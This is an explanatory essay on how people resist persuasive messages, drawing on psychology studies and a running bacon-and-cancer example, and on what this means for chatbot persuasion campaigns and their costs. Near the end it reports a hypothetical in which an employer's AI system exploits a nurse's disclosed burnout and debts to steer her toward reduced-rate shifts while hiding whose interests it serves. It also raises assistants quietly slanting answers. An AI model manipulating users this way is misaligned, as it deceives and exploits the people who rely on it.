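# How people resist persuasive messages, and what this means for persuasion by AI

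## What can a person do with an argument they do not want to accept?

Persuasion is an attempt to change someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour through communication that the person can inspect and reject. Doctors, advertisers, politicians and friends all attempt it, and they often fail. Psychologists have studied persuasion since the 1940s, and some of their research examines what people do with a message they would rather not agree with. This question has become more pressing because AI systems can now write an argument for almost any position, answer each objection as it comes, and do this with millions of people at once. To judge whether people's usual defences will work against these systems, we first need to know what those defences are.

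Manipulation differs from persuasion in that it works by hiding its aim or exploiting weaknesses in a person's judgment. The border between the two is not sharp. For example, an advertiser who puts a puppy in a car commercial is using something that isn't a reason to buy the car, but the advertiser hides nothing, and most viewers know why the puppy is there.

Psychologists also distinguish what a person believes to be true from their attitude, which is how favourably they judge something. eCampusOntario's *Exploring Attitudes*, a social psychology textbook chapter, defines an attitude as a relatively enduring evaluation of a person, a product, a social group or some other object. Someone can believe that bacon is bad for them, like it as much as ever, and keep buying it. A message can therefore change what people believe without changing their attitude, and researchers who measure only one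 of these learn little about the other.

### Resistance and plain failure

Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, distinguish outcome resistance, the absence of attitude change, from motivated resistance, in which a person actively tries to keep the attitude they have. A leaflet may change nobody's mind without any effort from the reader, because it is badly written, because nobody read past the first line, or because a rival campaign cancelled it out. Another reader considers the message, concludes that their own view was right, and does nothing more. Albarracín and Karan (2022), in *Resistance to Persuasion*, count such people as neither persuaded nor resisting.

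From the outside all of these cases look alike, because the usual measure is a rating, and an unchanged rating carries no trace of how it stayed unchanged. In a typical experiment people rate how far they agree with a statement, read or hear a message, and then rate the statement again. Researchers assign some participants at random to a control group, who give both ratings but see an unrelated message or none. On a scale from 0 to 100, the effect of the message in percentage points (pp) is

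effect = (after − before, message group) − (after − before, control group).

As an invented example, suppose the message group's average rises from 40 to 49 while the control group's rises from 40 to 42. The effect is 9 − 2 = 7 percentage points. Researchers subtract the control group's change because ratings also move for reasons unrelated to the message. People answer a little differently from day to day, and those chosen for their extreme first answers tend to answer closer to the middle the second time.

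The same average can also come from very different individual shifts. The average shift is 7 percentage points (pp) if everybody moves by 7 points, but also if one person in ten moves by 70 and the rest don't move. Some people move the other way. Percentage points also differ from per cent. A rise from 40 to 44 is 4 pp but an increase of 10 per cent, and a health warning can sound more or less alarming depending on which figure it uses.

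### An unwelcome finding about bacon

In October 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, announced that each 50 g of processed meat a person eats daily, roughly one hot dog or a couple of rashers of bacon, raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18 per cent. This is a good example of an argument that someone who enjoys bacon every morning does not want to accept. It comes from an expert body and rests on evidence, but acting on it would mean giving up something they enjoy.

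The 18 per cent is a relative increase, so its effect on one person depends on the risk that person already has. In Britain, roughly 6 people in 100 develop bowel cancer in their lifetime. An 18 per cent increase raises that to about 7.1, so about seven in 100 people who keep up the habit will get the disease instead of six. In the United States, where the lifetime risk is nearer 4 in 100, the same calculation gives about 4.7. These figures are approximate. The national averages include many people who eat bacon, so the starting risk for someone who eats none is a little lower. The 18 per cent also comes from studies that observed people's diets rather than assigning them.

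Eighteen per cent and one in a hundred describe the same fact. The eater in the rest of this section has heard the first number and may have worked out the second.

### Three ways of sorting the responses

The oldest of the well-known schemes comes from the Yale psychologist Robert Abelson, whose *Modes of resolution of belief dilemmas* (1959) is about what people do when two things they have in mind do not fit together. In the theory, as *Balancing Belief* (Borders, 2008) sets it out, a person likes (+) or dislikes (−) each of two elements and sees a relation between them. The relation is associative (+) if one element helps, includes or produces the other, and dissociative (−) if one hinders or destroys the other. The structure is balanced if the product of the three signs is positive. If it is negative, the person has a dilemma and is under pressure to resolve it. The bacon eater, for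 example, likes bacon (+) and being healthy (+) but has just learnt that bacon harms health (−), so the product is negative.

Abelson described four ways out:

- **Denial** attacks one of the three signs directly. The eater can deny the relation ("bacon does not cause cancer") or deny the value of an element ("I never much cared for bacon").
- **Bolstering** leaves the conflict in place and drowns it out, by piling up other good things connected with one of the elements.
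- **Differentiation** splits an element in two. Supermarket ham is the dangerous kind, and the ham from the butcher is something else. The bad half takes the blame and the good half keeps its plus sign.
- **Transcendence** goes in the opposite direction and joins the two elements in something larger. Pleasure and prudence are both parts of living well, and a person who lives well has room for each.

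He expected people to try these in a set order: denial, bolstering, denial again, differentiation, transcendence. Denial appears twice because a person can first reject the new information as irrelevant, then try a more considered denial if both that and bolstering fail. Differentiation and transcendence come late because they are harder. Splitting something one feels strongly about takes intellectual flexibility, and transcendence requires the person to already have a larger idea that both elements fit into.

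The order is plausible, but it is a conjecture about mental effort. Borders used the modes to classify how just over 300 churchgoers answered dilemmas about the Bible, but his survey cannot settle whether the order is right. He found Abelson's paper only after sending out the questionnaire, and the answer options did not cover every mode. Abelson was describing how people get rid of an inconsistency, which can mean accepting a message as well as resisting it. For example, someone who decides they never cared for bacon and stops eating it has used denial, but has also done what the health agency hoped.

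In *Strategies for Resisting Persuasion*, Jacks and Cameron (2003) asked participants to write an essay about how they respond when somebody challenges their views, then looked for recurring responses. They found the six they expected. People argue against the message (counterarguing), think of reasons for their own view without answering the message (attitude bolstering), get angry or upset (negative affect), keep to information that agrees with them (selective exposure), think of others who share their view (social validation), and dismiss the speaker (source derogation). Some participants described a seventh response that was new to the literature, telling themselves that nothing could change their mind.

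Fransen, Smit and Verlegh drew on research in marketing, health and political communication to group the ways people resist persuasion into four clusters. *Avoidance* means keeping away from the message by leaving the room, skipping the advertisement or not paying attention. *Contesting* means attacking the message's content, its source or the persuasive technique. In *biased processing*, people take in the message but interpret it in a way that limits its effect. They may give unwelcome information less weight, confine it to one narrow point, or conclude that the danger applies to other people. In *empowerment*, people strengthen their own position without challenging the message, by bolstering their existing view, seeking social validation or asserting their general confidence.

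The table below classifies the bacon eater's responses under each of these schemes. The placements under Abelson are approximate because he classified relations between ideas and did not include a speaker in his scheme. A dash means the scheme has no obvious category for the response.

| What the bacon eater does or says | Abelson | Jacks and Cameron | Fransen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the news report | – | selective exposure | avoidance |
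| "Bacon eaters also smoke more, so the studies prove nothing" | denial | counterarguing | contesting (content) |
| "That agency thinks everything causes cancer" | denial | source derogation | contesting (source) |
| "They picked 18 per cent because it sounds frightening" | denial | – | contesting (technique) |
| "I am sick of people telling me what to eat" | – | negative affect | – |
| "It is full of protein and it gets me through the morning" | bolstering | attitude bolstering | empowerment |
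| "Everyone I know eats it" | bolstering | social validation | empowerment |
| "Nothing will ever put me off bacon" | – | assertion of confidence | empowerment |
| "What counts in a food is taste and protein" | – | – | biased processing (weighting) |
| "Bad for the bowel, perhaps, but otherwise good for you" | – | – | biased processing (reducing impact) |
| "There is no bowel cancer in my family" | denial | – | biased processing (optimism bias) |
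| "That is factory ham, and mine comes from a butcher" | differentiation | – | – |
| "A good life needs pleasure as well as prudence" | transcendence | – | – |
| "A fascinating case of how epidemiologists infer causes" | – | – | – |
| "One more case in a hundred is too small to matter to me" | denial (of relevance) | – | biased processing, roughly |

All the schemes include attacking the claim and strengthening one's own side without addressing the claim, and everyone who has worked on the subject since seems to need both. The schemes otherwise differ according to what their makers were studying. Anger appears when researchers ask people what they do, but not in a theory of how ideas fit together. Differentiation and transcendence are missing from the later lists, which is a pity, because splitting a category is one of the more natural responses to an inconvenient generalisation.

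Ignoring an argument is avoidance, and rebutting it is contesting. Rationalisation is harder to classify. It means finding reasons afterwards for a view that one holds on other grounds, and it can look like a counterargument, a bolstering thought or a differentiation. It differs from these because the view does not depend on the reason given. Abelson (1986) illustrates this with a survey that Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross published in 1980. They asked strong supporters of the death penalty whether there was one fundamental reason for their support, and the great majority named deterrence. When asked to imagine completely clear evidence that the death penalty does not deter crime, over 90 per cent of these people said they would still support it. People may react differently to real evidence, but deterrence seems unlikely to have been the fundamental reason for most of them.

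None of the three schemes includes intellectualisation, in which a person treats a troubling message as an abstract topic so that it has no emotional or practical force. The closest category is inattention, but it fits poorly, because the eater who admires the epidemiology is paying close attention to the research, but not to what it means for their own diet.

The remaining option is to deny that the message is relevant, which is Abelson's first form of denial. Albarracín and Karan list several versions, in which people trivialise a message, call it exaggerated, or decide that it does not apply to them. All of these can be defences, but a person can also be correct that a risk is too small to matter to them. Someone may know that the habit raises their lifetime risk from about six in a hundred to about seven, and still prefer to eat the bacon. They have the facts right, and nobody else is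 in a much better position to weigh that small risk against a daily pleasure. The health agency is not wrong either, because one extra case in a hundred means 10,000 more cancers among a million people with the same habit.

The words are the same in both cases, so the difference must be in how the person arrived at them. One way to check is to imagine a larger increase, such as 180 per cent, which would raise the lifetime risk from 6 in 100 to nearly 17. An eater who would then reconsider was responding to the size of the risk. One who would call any figure "too small to matter" is like the death penalty supporters, and their reason for eating bacon is not that the risk is small.

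### Why people resist

Fransen and colleagues also proposed three motives for resistance and tied each to the responses it ought to produce.

A *threat to freedom* arises when a message seems to take a choice away. "You must stop eating bacon" is such a threat, even to people who were thinking of cutting down. The anger and opposition that follow are called reactance. Fransen and colleagues expect people in this state to contest the message and strengthen their own position. If the message threatens the freedom to hold a particular attitude, they expect people to bolster that attitude or think of others who share it. If it threatens a more general freedom, such as the freedom to remain undecided, they expect people to assert their confidence.

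*Reluctance to change* covers both a general dislike of change and an attachment to a particular view, especially one that is part of a person's identity. For example, if a man is known among his friends for his barbecues, accepting the finding could threaten his sense of who he is. Reluctance to change is predicted to lead to empowerment and biased processing.

*Concern about deception* is the wish not to be fooled. It should lead to contesting, because someone who suspects a trick looks for flaws in the argument, the speaker or the technique. Past experience can strengthen this concern, as when people who have caught one advertiser lying become sceptical of unrelated advertisers.

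Avoidance can follow from any of the three, but only if the person sees the message coming.

These predictions were proposals, and in 2015 Fransen and colleagues knew of no research that had tested how different motives lead to different responses. Several of the motives did not yet have a measure. Even if the predictions are right, an observer who sees somebody arguing back cannot tell from this alone what is motivating them, because a threat to freedom and a concern about deception both lead to contesting, and a threat to freedom and a reluctance to change both lead to empowerment.

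The list of motives is not settled either. Albarracín and Karan use three: accuracy, defence of a consistent self, and social motives, which include reactance. A clear advantage of their scheme is that the same motives also explain why people give in. For example, a person who wants to be accurate will reject a bad argument and accept a good one. On this view, concern about deception is partly a wish to be right, so a persuader who can satisfy it removes the reason for resisting.

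### What people say they do, and what goes with holding firm

After the essays, Jacks and Cameron asked two more groups, one about abortion and the other about the death penalty, how likely they were to use each of the seven responses to defend their views. People said they would mostly bolster and counterargue, and they rated source derogation among the responses they were least likely to use.

Cameron, Jacks and O'Brien (2002), in *An Experimental Examination of Strategies for Resisting Persuasion*, describe a fourth study in which people received an actual message about the death penalty and listed the thoughts that came to mind. The three most frequent responses were counterarguing, bolstering and source derogation. People had said they would rarely use source derogation, probably because they don't like to admit to insulting a speaker, and those who scored high on a measure of wanting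 to look good were especially averse to it. Counterarguing was most clearly associated with resistance, while bolstering was common but did not predict it.

In *Let Me Think about It*, Valli and Nai (2022) tried to compare the full range of resistance strategies in one study. They recruited 528 Americans online in April 2020 and asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, how far they favoured a plan for parties to put forward women in at least 30 per cent of contested races for Congress. Each person then read a statement by a senator arguing for the other side, answered questions about how they had reacted, and rated the plan again. The questions covered eight strategies, the seven from Jacks and Cameron plus suspicion of the persuasive technique.

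Of the 490 people with both ratings, 46 per cent did not change their position, 38 per cent moved towards the senator's position and 16 per cent moved away from it. Only two of the eight strategies, counterarguing and suspicion about the technique, were reliably associated with less persuasion. Each additional point on the seven-point measure of counterarguing was associated with 0.37 points less change, and each point of suspicion with 0.21 less. Derogating the source, getting angry, asserting confidence, thinking of like-minded people and choosing congenial articles made no detectable difference. Bolstering showed a slight tendency towards more persuasion.

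Valli and Nai also averaged the eight strategies into one index of resistance. People at the bottom of the index had a predicted shift of 2.7 points towards the senator, and people at the top a shift of 0.9 points away. They conclude that overall effort matters more than any single strategy, but it is at least as likely that two strategies, counterarguing and suspicion of the technique, produced most of the effect and the other six added little. The predicted change is 2.2 points smaller for people with the highest score on counterarguing than for those with the lowest, and the equivalent figure for suspicion is 1.3. Together these equal nearly all of the 3.6-point difference across the index. The model with eight separate strategies also explains more of the variation in opinion change than the model with the index (21 per cent against 15), although adding terms to a model always improves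 its fit somewhat.

Two larger problems make it hard to read any of this as cause and effect. The study had no control group who rated the plan twice without seeing an argument. People with more extreme first opinions changed more, but this might equally be persuasion or a drift towards the middle that would have happened without the argument. The participants also did not, on the whole, see the senator's statement as conflicting with their own view, so many may have had little to resist.

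Self-report is also a weak measure. People described their reactions after reading the statement, when they already knew whether it had moved them, and someone who had not changed their mind could easily conclude that they must have argued back. People also don't have a reliable view of their own thinking. Valli and Nai themselves warn that how much people believe they thought about a message is not the same as how much they did. Asking people to list their thoughts straight after a message is better, but it favors thoughts about the message itself. In Jacks and Cameron's fourth study, only 6 of the 109 relevant thoughts were assertions of confidence, although people had rated this as something they were fairly likely to do. Perhaps they did assert their confidence but saw no point in writing it down.

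Researchers can get around the problem by assigning the responses. Cameron and colleagues played a four-minute speech against the death penalty to 72 students who supported it. The students then copied out four sentences, supposedly as handwriting samples for research on lie detection. Depending on the group, the sentences were counterarguments, bolstering thoughts, insults to the speaker, expressions of anger, assertions of confidence, or neutral remarks. The researchers compared the students' attitudes on a nine-point scale with their ratings from about four weeks earlier.

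Students who had copied neutral sentences moved 3.4 points towards the speaker. Those who had copied angry sentences moved reliably less (0.9 points), as did those who had copied assertions of confidence (1.4) or bolstering thoughts (1.6). Students who had copied counterarguments (2.7) or insults (2.4) did not move reliably less than the neutral group.

This result looks less like a reversal of the earlier findings when compared with 30 further students who heard the speech and copied nothing. They moved 0.9 points, the same as the group that resisted best. Half of them had produced at least one counterargument of their own and nearly nine in ten a bolstering thought, and the more they produced of either, the less they changed. Cameron and colleagues conclude that the ready-made counterarguments got in the way of better ones that the students would have found for themselves, which fits the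 results. The neutral group is also a poor baseline, because copying sentences seems to have interfered with resistance and two of the four neutral sentences repeated the speaker's own arguments. With about twelve students in each copying group, the ranking of the strategies is unreliable.

In all three studies in which people faced a real message, coming up with their own counterarguments was associated with less attitude change. The results for bolstering and anger conflict. Source derogation, which people use even though they say they don't, did not reliably protect them from persuasion. The study of students may not have been a fair test of it, though, because the insults called the speaker, a professor of sociology, stupid.

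## How do people avoid or ignore messages?

The bacon eater who skips the news report needs the least effort of anyone in the table above. They never hear the report's argument, so they don't have to rebut it or look for new reasons to keep liking bacon.

### Leaving, skipping and not looking

Fransen and colleagues draw on advertising research to describe physical, mechanical and cognitive avoidance. Physical avoidance includes leaving the room, and some shoppers even cross the street to avoid a salesperson. Mechanical avoidance uses a device or software, such as a remote control to change the channel or a program that blocks advertisements. Cognitive avoidance means paying no attention to a message in plain view. Eye-tracking researchers have found that people browsing the web avoid looking at banner advertisements, a habit known as banner blindness.

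Advertisers may still pay for a banner that goes unnoticed, because they often buy online advertisements by the thousand impressions, and an impression only means that the advertisement appeared on somebody's screen.

People often ignore a message without resisting it. Someone who scrolls past a banner for a mortgage may have nothing against mortgages. To show that people avoid a message because of its content, a researcher has to vary the content. In an experiment that Fransen and colleagues cite, smokers paid more attention to a message that smoking is harmless than to one that it is a serious risk, while non-smokers paid more attention to the message about the risk. Style also affects avoidance, as television viewers avoid informational commercials more often than emotional or entertaining ones.

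### What people choose to read

Selective exposure is the habit of keeping to information that agrees with one's views. In the usual experiment, people state an opinion or make a decision and then pick what to read from a list of titles, half of which support their side. In a 1961 study, for example, mothers said whether heredity or environment mattered more in a child's development and then chose between two speeches. The great majority chose the one that favoured their own view.

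Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, combined 91 such studies with just under 8,000 participants. They expressed the preference for agreeing material as d, the gap between the two preferences measured in standard deviations, and found an average of 0.36. They also converted this into odds:

odds = e^(1.81 × d) = e^(1.81 × 0.36) ≈ 1.92.

If people choose between one article that agrees with their view and one that opposes it, odds of 1.92 to 1 mean that they choose the agreeing article about 66 per cent of the time. The table applies the same conversion to some of the circumstances that Hart and colleagues compared.

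| Circumstances | d | Agreeing article chosen |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.36 | 66% |
| Issue tied to the person's values | 0.51 | 72% |
| Issue not tied to values | 0.24 | 61% |
| Low confidence in own view | 0.45 | 69% |
| High confidence in own view | 0.23 | 60% |
| Agreeing articles come from novices or peers | 0.00 | 50% |
| Agreeing side more useful for the task | 0.54 | 73% |
| Opposing side more useful for the task | −0.39 | 33% |

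One explanation for the result on confidence is that people who expect to be able to answer the other side have less reason to avoid it. A 1969 experiment fits this explanation. People preferred articles that agreed with them when experts had written them, but leaned towards opposing articles when the writers were novices, whose arguments they could expect to refute easily. If this is right, the people who are least sure of themselves could be more likely to avoid an AI persuader with a reputation for having an answer to everything.

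The reversal in the last row is as large as the ordinary bias. It appeared, for instance, when people were about to debate and needed to know what their opponents would say. The University of Illinois' *Those unsure of own ideas more resistant to views of others*, a press release about the research, gives the example of a buyer who loves a house but still has it inspected. Only 11 of the 300 groups in the analysis were in this position, so the size of the reversal is uncertain, but its direction makes sense because people will look at unwelcome information when they need it.

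These figures come mostly from students in laboratories, and half of the results date from 1981 or earlier. *Investigating the impact of narrativity on the congeniality bias* also points out that participants must choose between supporting and opposing material on a topic the researchers picked, which may exaggerate selective exposure. At home, they could read about something unrelated. On the other hand, people outside the laboratory rarely get a balanced choice, because their friends and usual news sources mostly agree with them already. They can go for weeks without hearing the other side, even if they never decide to avoid it.

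### Paying people to hear the other side

Frimer, Skitka and Motyl (2017), in *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure*, tested whether money would overcome people's preference for messages they agree with. In September 2015 they asked 202 Americans whether same-sex marriage should be legal throughout the United States. Each person could then read eight statements against their own position and enter a draw for $10, or read eight statements supporting it and enter a draw for $7. Sixty-three per cent chose the supporting statements and the $7 draw, with little difference between supporters of same-sex marriage (64 per cent) and opponents (61 per cent). In a repeat with 245 new people, 62 per cent made the same choice.

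If one of the 202 participants won the draw, the extra $3 was worth an average of about a cent and a half to each of them. Frimer and colleagues did not tell people their chances of winning, and they note that the study lacked a control condition with texts that neither supported nor challenged the reader's views. The experiment shows that a very small incentive does not get most people to read the other side, but it cannot show what a much larger one would do.

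In their other studies, people rated how interested they were in various activities, from −100 to 100. Americans who had voted for Obama or Romney in 2012 rated hearing from the other side's supporters about as appealing as taking out the trash, and more appealing than having a tooth pulled. They felt they knew less about their opponents' reasons than about their allies', so prior knowledge doesn't explain their lack of interest. They expected listening to be tiring and frustrating, and thought it might damage their relationship with the speaker. Concern about the relationship should be weaker with a chatbot, because there is no friendship to lose, but listening to one could be just as tiring and frustrating.

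In a smaller Canadian comparison, Frimer and colleagues separated a preference for agreement from an aversion to disagreement, which most of this research does not do. They used undecided voters as a baseline. Supporters of the left-wing New Democrats were more interested than undecided voters in hearing from their own side and less interested in hearing from Conservatives. Conservatives were also more interested in hearing from their own side, but they were no less interested than undecided voters in hearing from their opponents. The sample included only 28 Conservatives, so this is weak evidence of a difference between the parties. It does show that people can prefer agreement without being averse to disagreement, and someone with only that preference may well stay when an opposing argument begins.

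### Experiments with a captive audience

Participants in most experiments on AI persuasion have little chance to use any of these defences. Researchers pay them to talk to a chatbot about a subject the researchers chose. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), the participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money. In the median chatbot conversation, the participant took four turns and typed 90 to 100 words in all.

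Chen and colleagues use the political scientist John Zaller's two-step description of persuasion, in which a person first receives a message and then accepts or rejects it. Their experiment pays people to converse, which ensures that they receive the message, so it measures only whether they accept it. This is a sensible way to test whether an argument works, just as a drug trial has to make sure that patients take the drug, but it doesn't show how many people would listen to the argument unprompted.

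According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AI persuaded people most effectively in long conversations packed with information. Such conversations take a lot of effort, and it is unclear to what extent people would have them voluntarily. For comparison, television viewers are quickest to avoid informational messages.

Chen and colleagues tested whether people would talk to a chatbot by advertising it on Meta's platforms. They spent $199.74 on a first set of advertisements and got 55 conversations in which the user wrote at least one message. They then offered $1 to anyone who would talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw this offer, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 (0.9 per cent) wrote two or more. A political campaign might get even fewer replies, because people tend to respond more readily to a university. The experiment cannot explain why the other 99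 per cent stayed away. Most of them probably gave the offer no thought, though the reason makes no difference to the persuader.

The Oxford researcher Felix Simon sees people's tendency to avoid or ignore messages as the main limit on AI persuasion. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he accepts that chatbots change minds in experiments, but calls persuasiveness the easy part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that AI systems can win a debate with people but cannot make them listen.

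Producing text cheaply does not solve this problem and may make it worse. Social Europe's *Taking the Battle for Human Attention Seriously* (2026) quotes Herbert Simon's 1971 warning that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." If one campaign can run a million chatbots, so can its rivals, but voters will have no more free time. However, attention was scarce long before chatbots, and campaigns have always bought it, so the practical question is how much it costs.

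### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with a conventional advertisement. Simon cites $48 to $75, the range in the later journal version.

Both estimates start from an experiment on whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Five weeks after watching a video or talking to a chatbot, about 5 percentage points more people supported the policy than in the control group. The video and the chatbot had about the same effect.

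Chen and colleagues reduced this figure for the advertisement because people pay less attention outside an experiment. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would remain if the message were a YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip. The median answer was 14 per cent and the lowest was 1 per cent. Chen and colleagues used the lowest, which leaves 0.05 percentage points, or one person in 2,000. At $50 per thousand impressions, each view costs 5 cents, so persuading one voter costs $0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100.

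The estimate for the chatbot uses the full effect of 5 percentage points, or one person persuaded in every 20. A conversation cost $2.39 through Prolific, $2.64 through the advertisement that offered a dollar, and $3.68 through the one that offered no payment. The cost per person persuaded was therefore about $48, $53 and $74, respectively.

The comparison therefore cuts the advertisement's effect by 99 per cent but doesn't reduce the chatbot's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this. They chose the lowest guess because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate them, but the result depends on this choice. Under the median guess, the advertisement keeps 14 per cent of its effect and costs about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. If the chatbot also kept only 14 per cent of its effect, its cost would rise to between $340 and $530. The chatbot should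 probably keep more than the advertisement, because someone who chose to have a conversation is at least paying attention, but the model includes no evidence on how much more. The term "persuaded voter" is also too strong, because these people only expressed support for a tuition policy in a survey and did not change a vote.

Scale is also a problem. By this estimate, talking to all of Prolific's roughly 110,000 active US users would win about 5,500 votes, and showing the one-dollar offer to 130 million Americans would win about 57,000.

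A simpler example with invented figures shows how much depends on the share of people who engage. Suppose a campaign sends a million people an invitation to chat, at a cost of 1 cent each. Every conversation costs another 5 cents to run, and one in 20 people who have one changes their vote. Then

votes changed = invitations × share who engage × share of those who change their vote.

| Share who engage | Conversations | Votes changed | Cost per vote |
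|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 50 | $201 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 500 | $21 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 5,000 | $3 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 25,000 | $1.40 |

Doubling a chatbot's persuasive power has the same effect on votes as doubling the share of people who talk to it, but when few people engage, there is more room to raise engagement. Suppose a chatbot is offered to a million people and changes the votes of 5 per cent of those who talk to it. If half the million talk to it, it wins 25,000 votes. If only 1 per cent do, even a chatbot that changed the vote of everyone who talked to it would win only 10,000.

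The example is too favorable to the campaign in one respect, because it assumes that one in 20 people will change their vote regardless of who takes part. As research on selective exposure would predict, many of the people who accept an invitation to discuss a candidate are likely to support that candidate already, so the campaign can't gain their votes. Chen and colleagues also found from the transcripts that the people they recruited through Meta were less persuadable or less engaged than the paid participants on Prolific.

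### When the user starts the conversation

A persuader only needs to send invitations if people would not otherwise start a conversation. Chen and colleagues themselves cite an estimate that six well-known chatbots, including ChatGPT, already had 121 million daily users in March 2025. These people open the conversation, choose the subject and read the answer because they want it, so whoever controls the assistant can reach them without paying to invite them.

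Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) contrasts AI chatbots with a used car salesman, whose motive is obvious and whom the customer can walk away from. It imagines a nurse who has told her employer's AI system about her burnout, her divorce and her money troubles. Her short-staffed hospital offers extra shifts at a reduced rate, and she asks the chatbot whether to take them. The chatbot can use what she has told it to pick the argument that will work on her, and she does not know whose interests it serves. People can only avoid a persuasive message if they recognise it as one, so avoidance does not help her. If the system hides its aim, it is manipulating her rather than persuading her.

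People also come to an assistant because they need something, and Hart and colleagues found that people in that situation chose opposing information. A voter who would never click on a candidate's advertisement might well ask a chatbot to explain the candidate's tax plan. In *Believe Me*, Restructured News worries less that chatbots will overwhelm people with arguments than that users will not know whether the systems they rely on for information are honest and impartial.

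Outsiders may be able to influence an assistant's answers without owning it. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* predicts that people will increasingly write for AI models to get their content into the answers, much as they now write for search engines. The competition for attention would then continue, with writers aiming at the assistant.

This reply to Simon is strong, but the experimental results don't apply unchanged to slanted answers. The chatbots in those experiments argued openly for one position over several turns, and a slanted sentence in an answer about tax would probably persuade people less, at least on a single occasion. Users also still choose the subject. If an assistant brings up the election when someone asks for a soup recipe, the user can ignore it, as they would an advertisement, or switch to a competitor. A slant in the answers to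 questions people do ask would be much harder to notice. Daily Maverick points out that these conversations are private, so the journalists and watchdogs who can expose a misleading campaign advertisement would never see the slant.

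## Does arguing back protect people, and do they argue back at AI?

People who listen to an unwelcome message can still argue with it, aloud or in their heads. Jacks and Cameron, and later Valli and Nai, found that people who did this changed their minds less. This doesn't show that arguing protected them, because people who were never going to change their minds may produce objections anyway. Researchers had to interfere with counterarguing to test whether it makes people harder to persuade.

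### From noticing a conflict to keeping the attitude

Before arguing back, the bacon eater has to notice that the cancer finding conflicts with something they think or want. A health warning makes the conflict obvious, but a slanted answer from an AI assistant may not. The eater then searches their memory for an objection, and may think that people who eat a lot of bacon also smoke more. Their success depends on what they know, how much time they have and how much they care.

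The eater must then weigh the objection. The one about smoking is reasonable, but researchers usually adjust their figures for smoking. An eater who knows this will give the objection little weight, while one who doesn't may think it settles the matter. If the objections seem to outweigh the claim, the eater's attitude stays the same. Otherwise, it changes, or the eater looks for another way to resist the claim.

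To observe this process, researchers usually count the thoughts that people list after a message. A rough measure is

balance of thoughts = thoughts favourable to the message − thoughts unfavourable to it.

A person who lists one supporting thought and four objections scores −3, and should on average be harder to persuade than someone who scores +2. The measure's flaw is that it counts strong and weak objections equally.

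Bolstering can look like counterarguing in a list of thoughts. One argument in the speech that Cameron and colleagues played against the death penalty was that murder rates are no different in states that have it. A supporter of the death penalty who replies that those states also differ in poverty and policing is counterarguing. A supporter who thinks that murderers deserve to die is bolstering, because that thought backs up their own view without answering the claim about murder rates.

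The difference could matter a good deal when the persuader can reply. If the persuader produces a comparison of states that accounts for poverty and policing, the supporter loses the counterargument and has to face the original claim again. The thought that murderers deserve to die does not depend on murder rates, so no statistic about them will dislodge it. Bolstering might therefore hold up better than counterarguing against an opponent who can answer every objection. Cameron and colleagues' experiment did not test this, because it used a recorded speech.

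### Experiments that stopped people from arguing

Festinger and Maccoby (1964), in *On Resistance to Persuasive Communications*, looked for a way to distract people while still letting them hear a message. Some college fraternity members watched a film of a speaker attacking fraternities. Others heard the same speech while watching an unrelated, amusing short film. Those who watched the amusing film ended up less favourable to fraternities than those who watched the speaker. Among students who belonged to no fraternity, and so had little to defend, the choice of film made no such difference.

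Festinger and Maccoby inferred that the film had kept the members from arguing in their heads, but they didn't measure the arguing, and the film may simply have put people in a good mood. In *Distraction Increases Yielding to Propaganda by Inhibiting Counterarguing*, Osterhouse and Brock (1970) used a duller distraction, having participants call out which lights were flashing on a panel while they listened to a message they disagreed with. The more demanding the task, the fewer counterarguments participants listed and the more they agreed with the message.

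Distracted listeners might instead have agreed to justify their effort, since listening while doing something else is hard work and people tend to value what they have worked for. Petty, Wells and Brock (1976) tested both explanations in *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda*. Students heard either strong or weak arguments about tuition fees while recording where an X appeared on a screen. If distraction works through effort, it should increase agreement in both cases, but if it works by interrupting thought, its effect should depend on which thoughts it interrupts. Distraction increased agreement with the weak arguments and reduced agreement with the strong ones, as the second explanation predicts.

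The invented figures below show why interrupted thinking would have this effect. They assume that distraction halves the number of thoughts of every kind.

| Arguments | Listener | Favourable thoughts | Unfavourable thoughts | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | attentive | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| Weak | distracted | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Strong | attentive | 6 | 2 | +4 |
| Strong | distracted | 3 | 1 | +2 |

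A University of British Columbia thesis, *The effects of inoculation, distraction and sensory deprivation on attitude change* (1976), tested distraction with cultural truisms, beliefs that hardly anyone disputes, such as that people should brush their teeth after meals. People have never had to defend these beliefs, so they have few counterarguments ready. Distraction did not make them easier to persuade. This is what one would expect if distraction works by blocking counterarguments, but finding no effect is weak evidence, and the thesis recommends repeating the test on a more controversial topic.

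So counterarguing causes some of the resistance that accompanies it, at least among students who hear a single speech. But it mainly protects people from weak messages, whose flaws they can find. Thinking hard about a strong message helps to persuade them. An AI system that supplies good evidence may therefore be most persuasive to the people who pay the most attention.

### Looking harder for flaws

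People scrutinize arguments more closely when they disagree with them. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, gave people short arguments on topics such as the death penalty and asked how strong each one was. People took longer over arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried more often to refute them, and judged them weaker. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found the same bias in students who read arguments about gun control and affirmative action. It was strongest among those who knew the most about politics, which makes sense because people who know more have more objections to recall.

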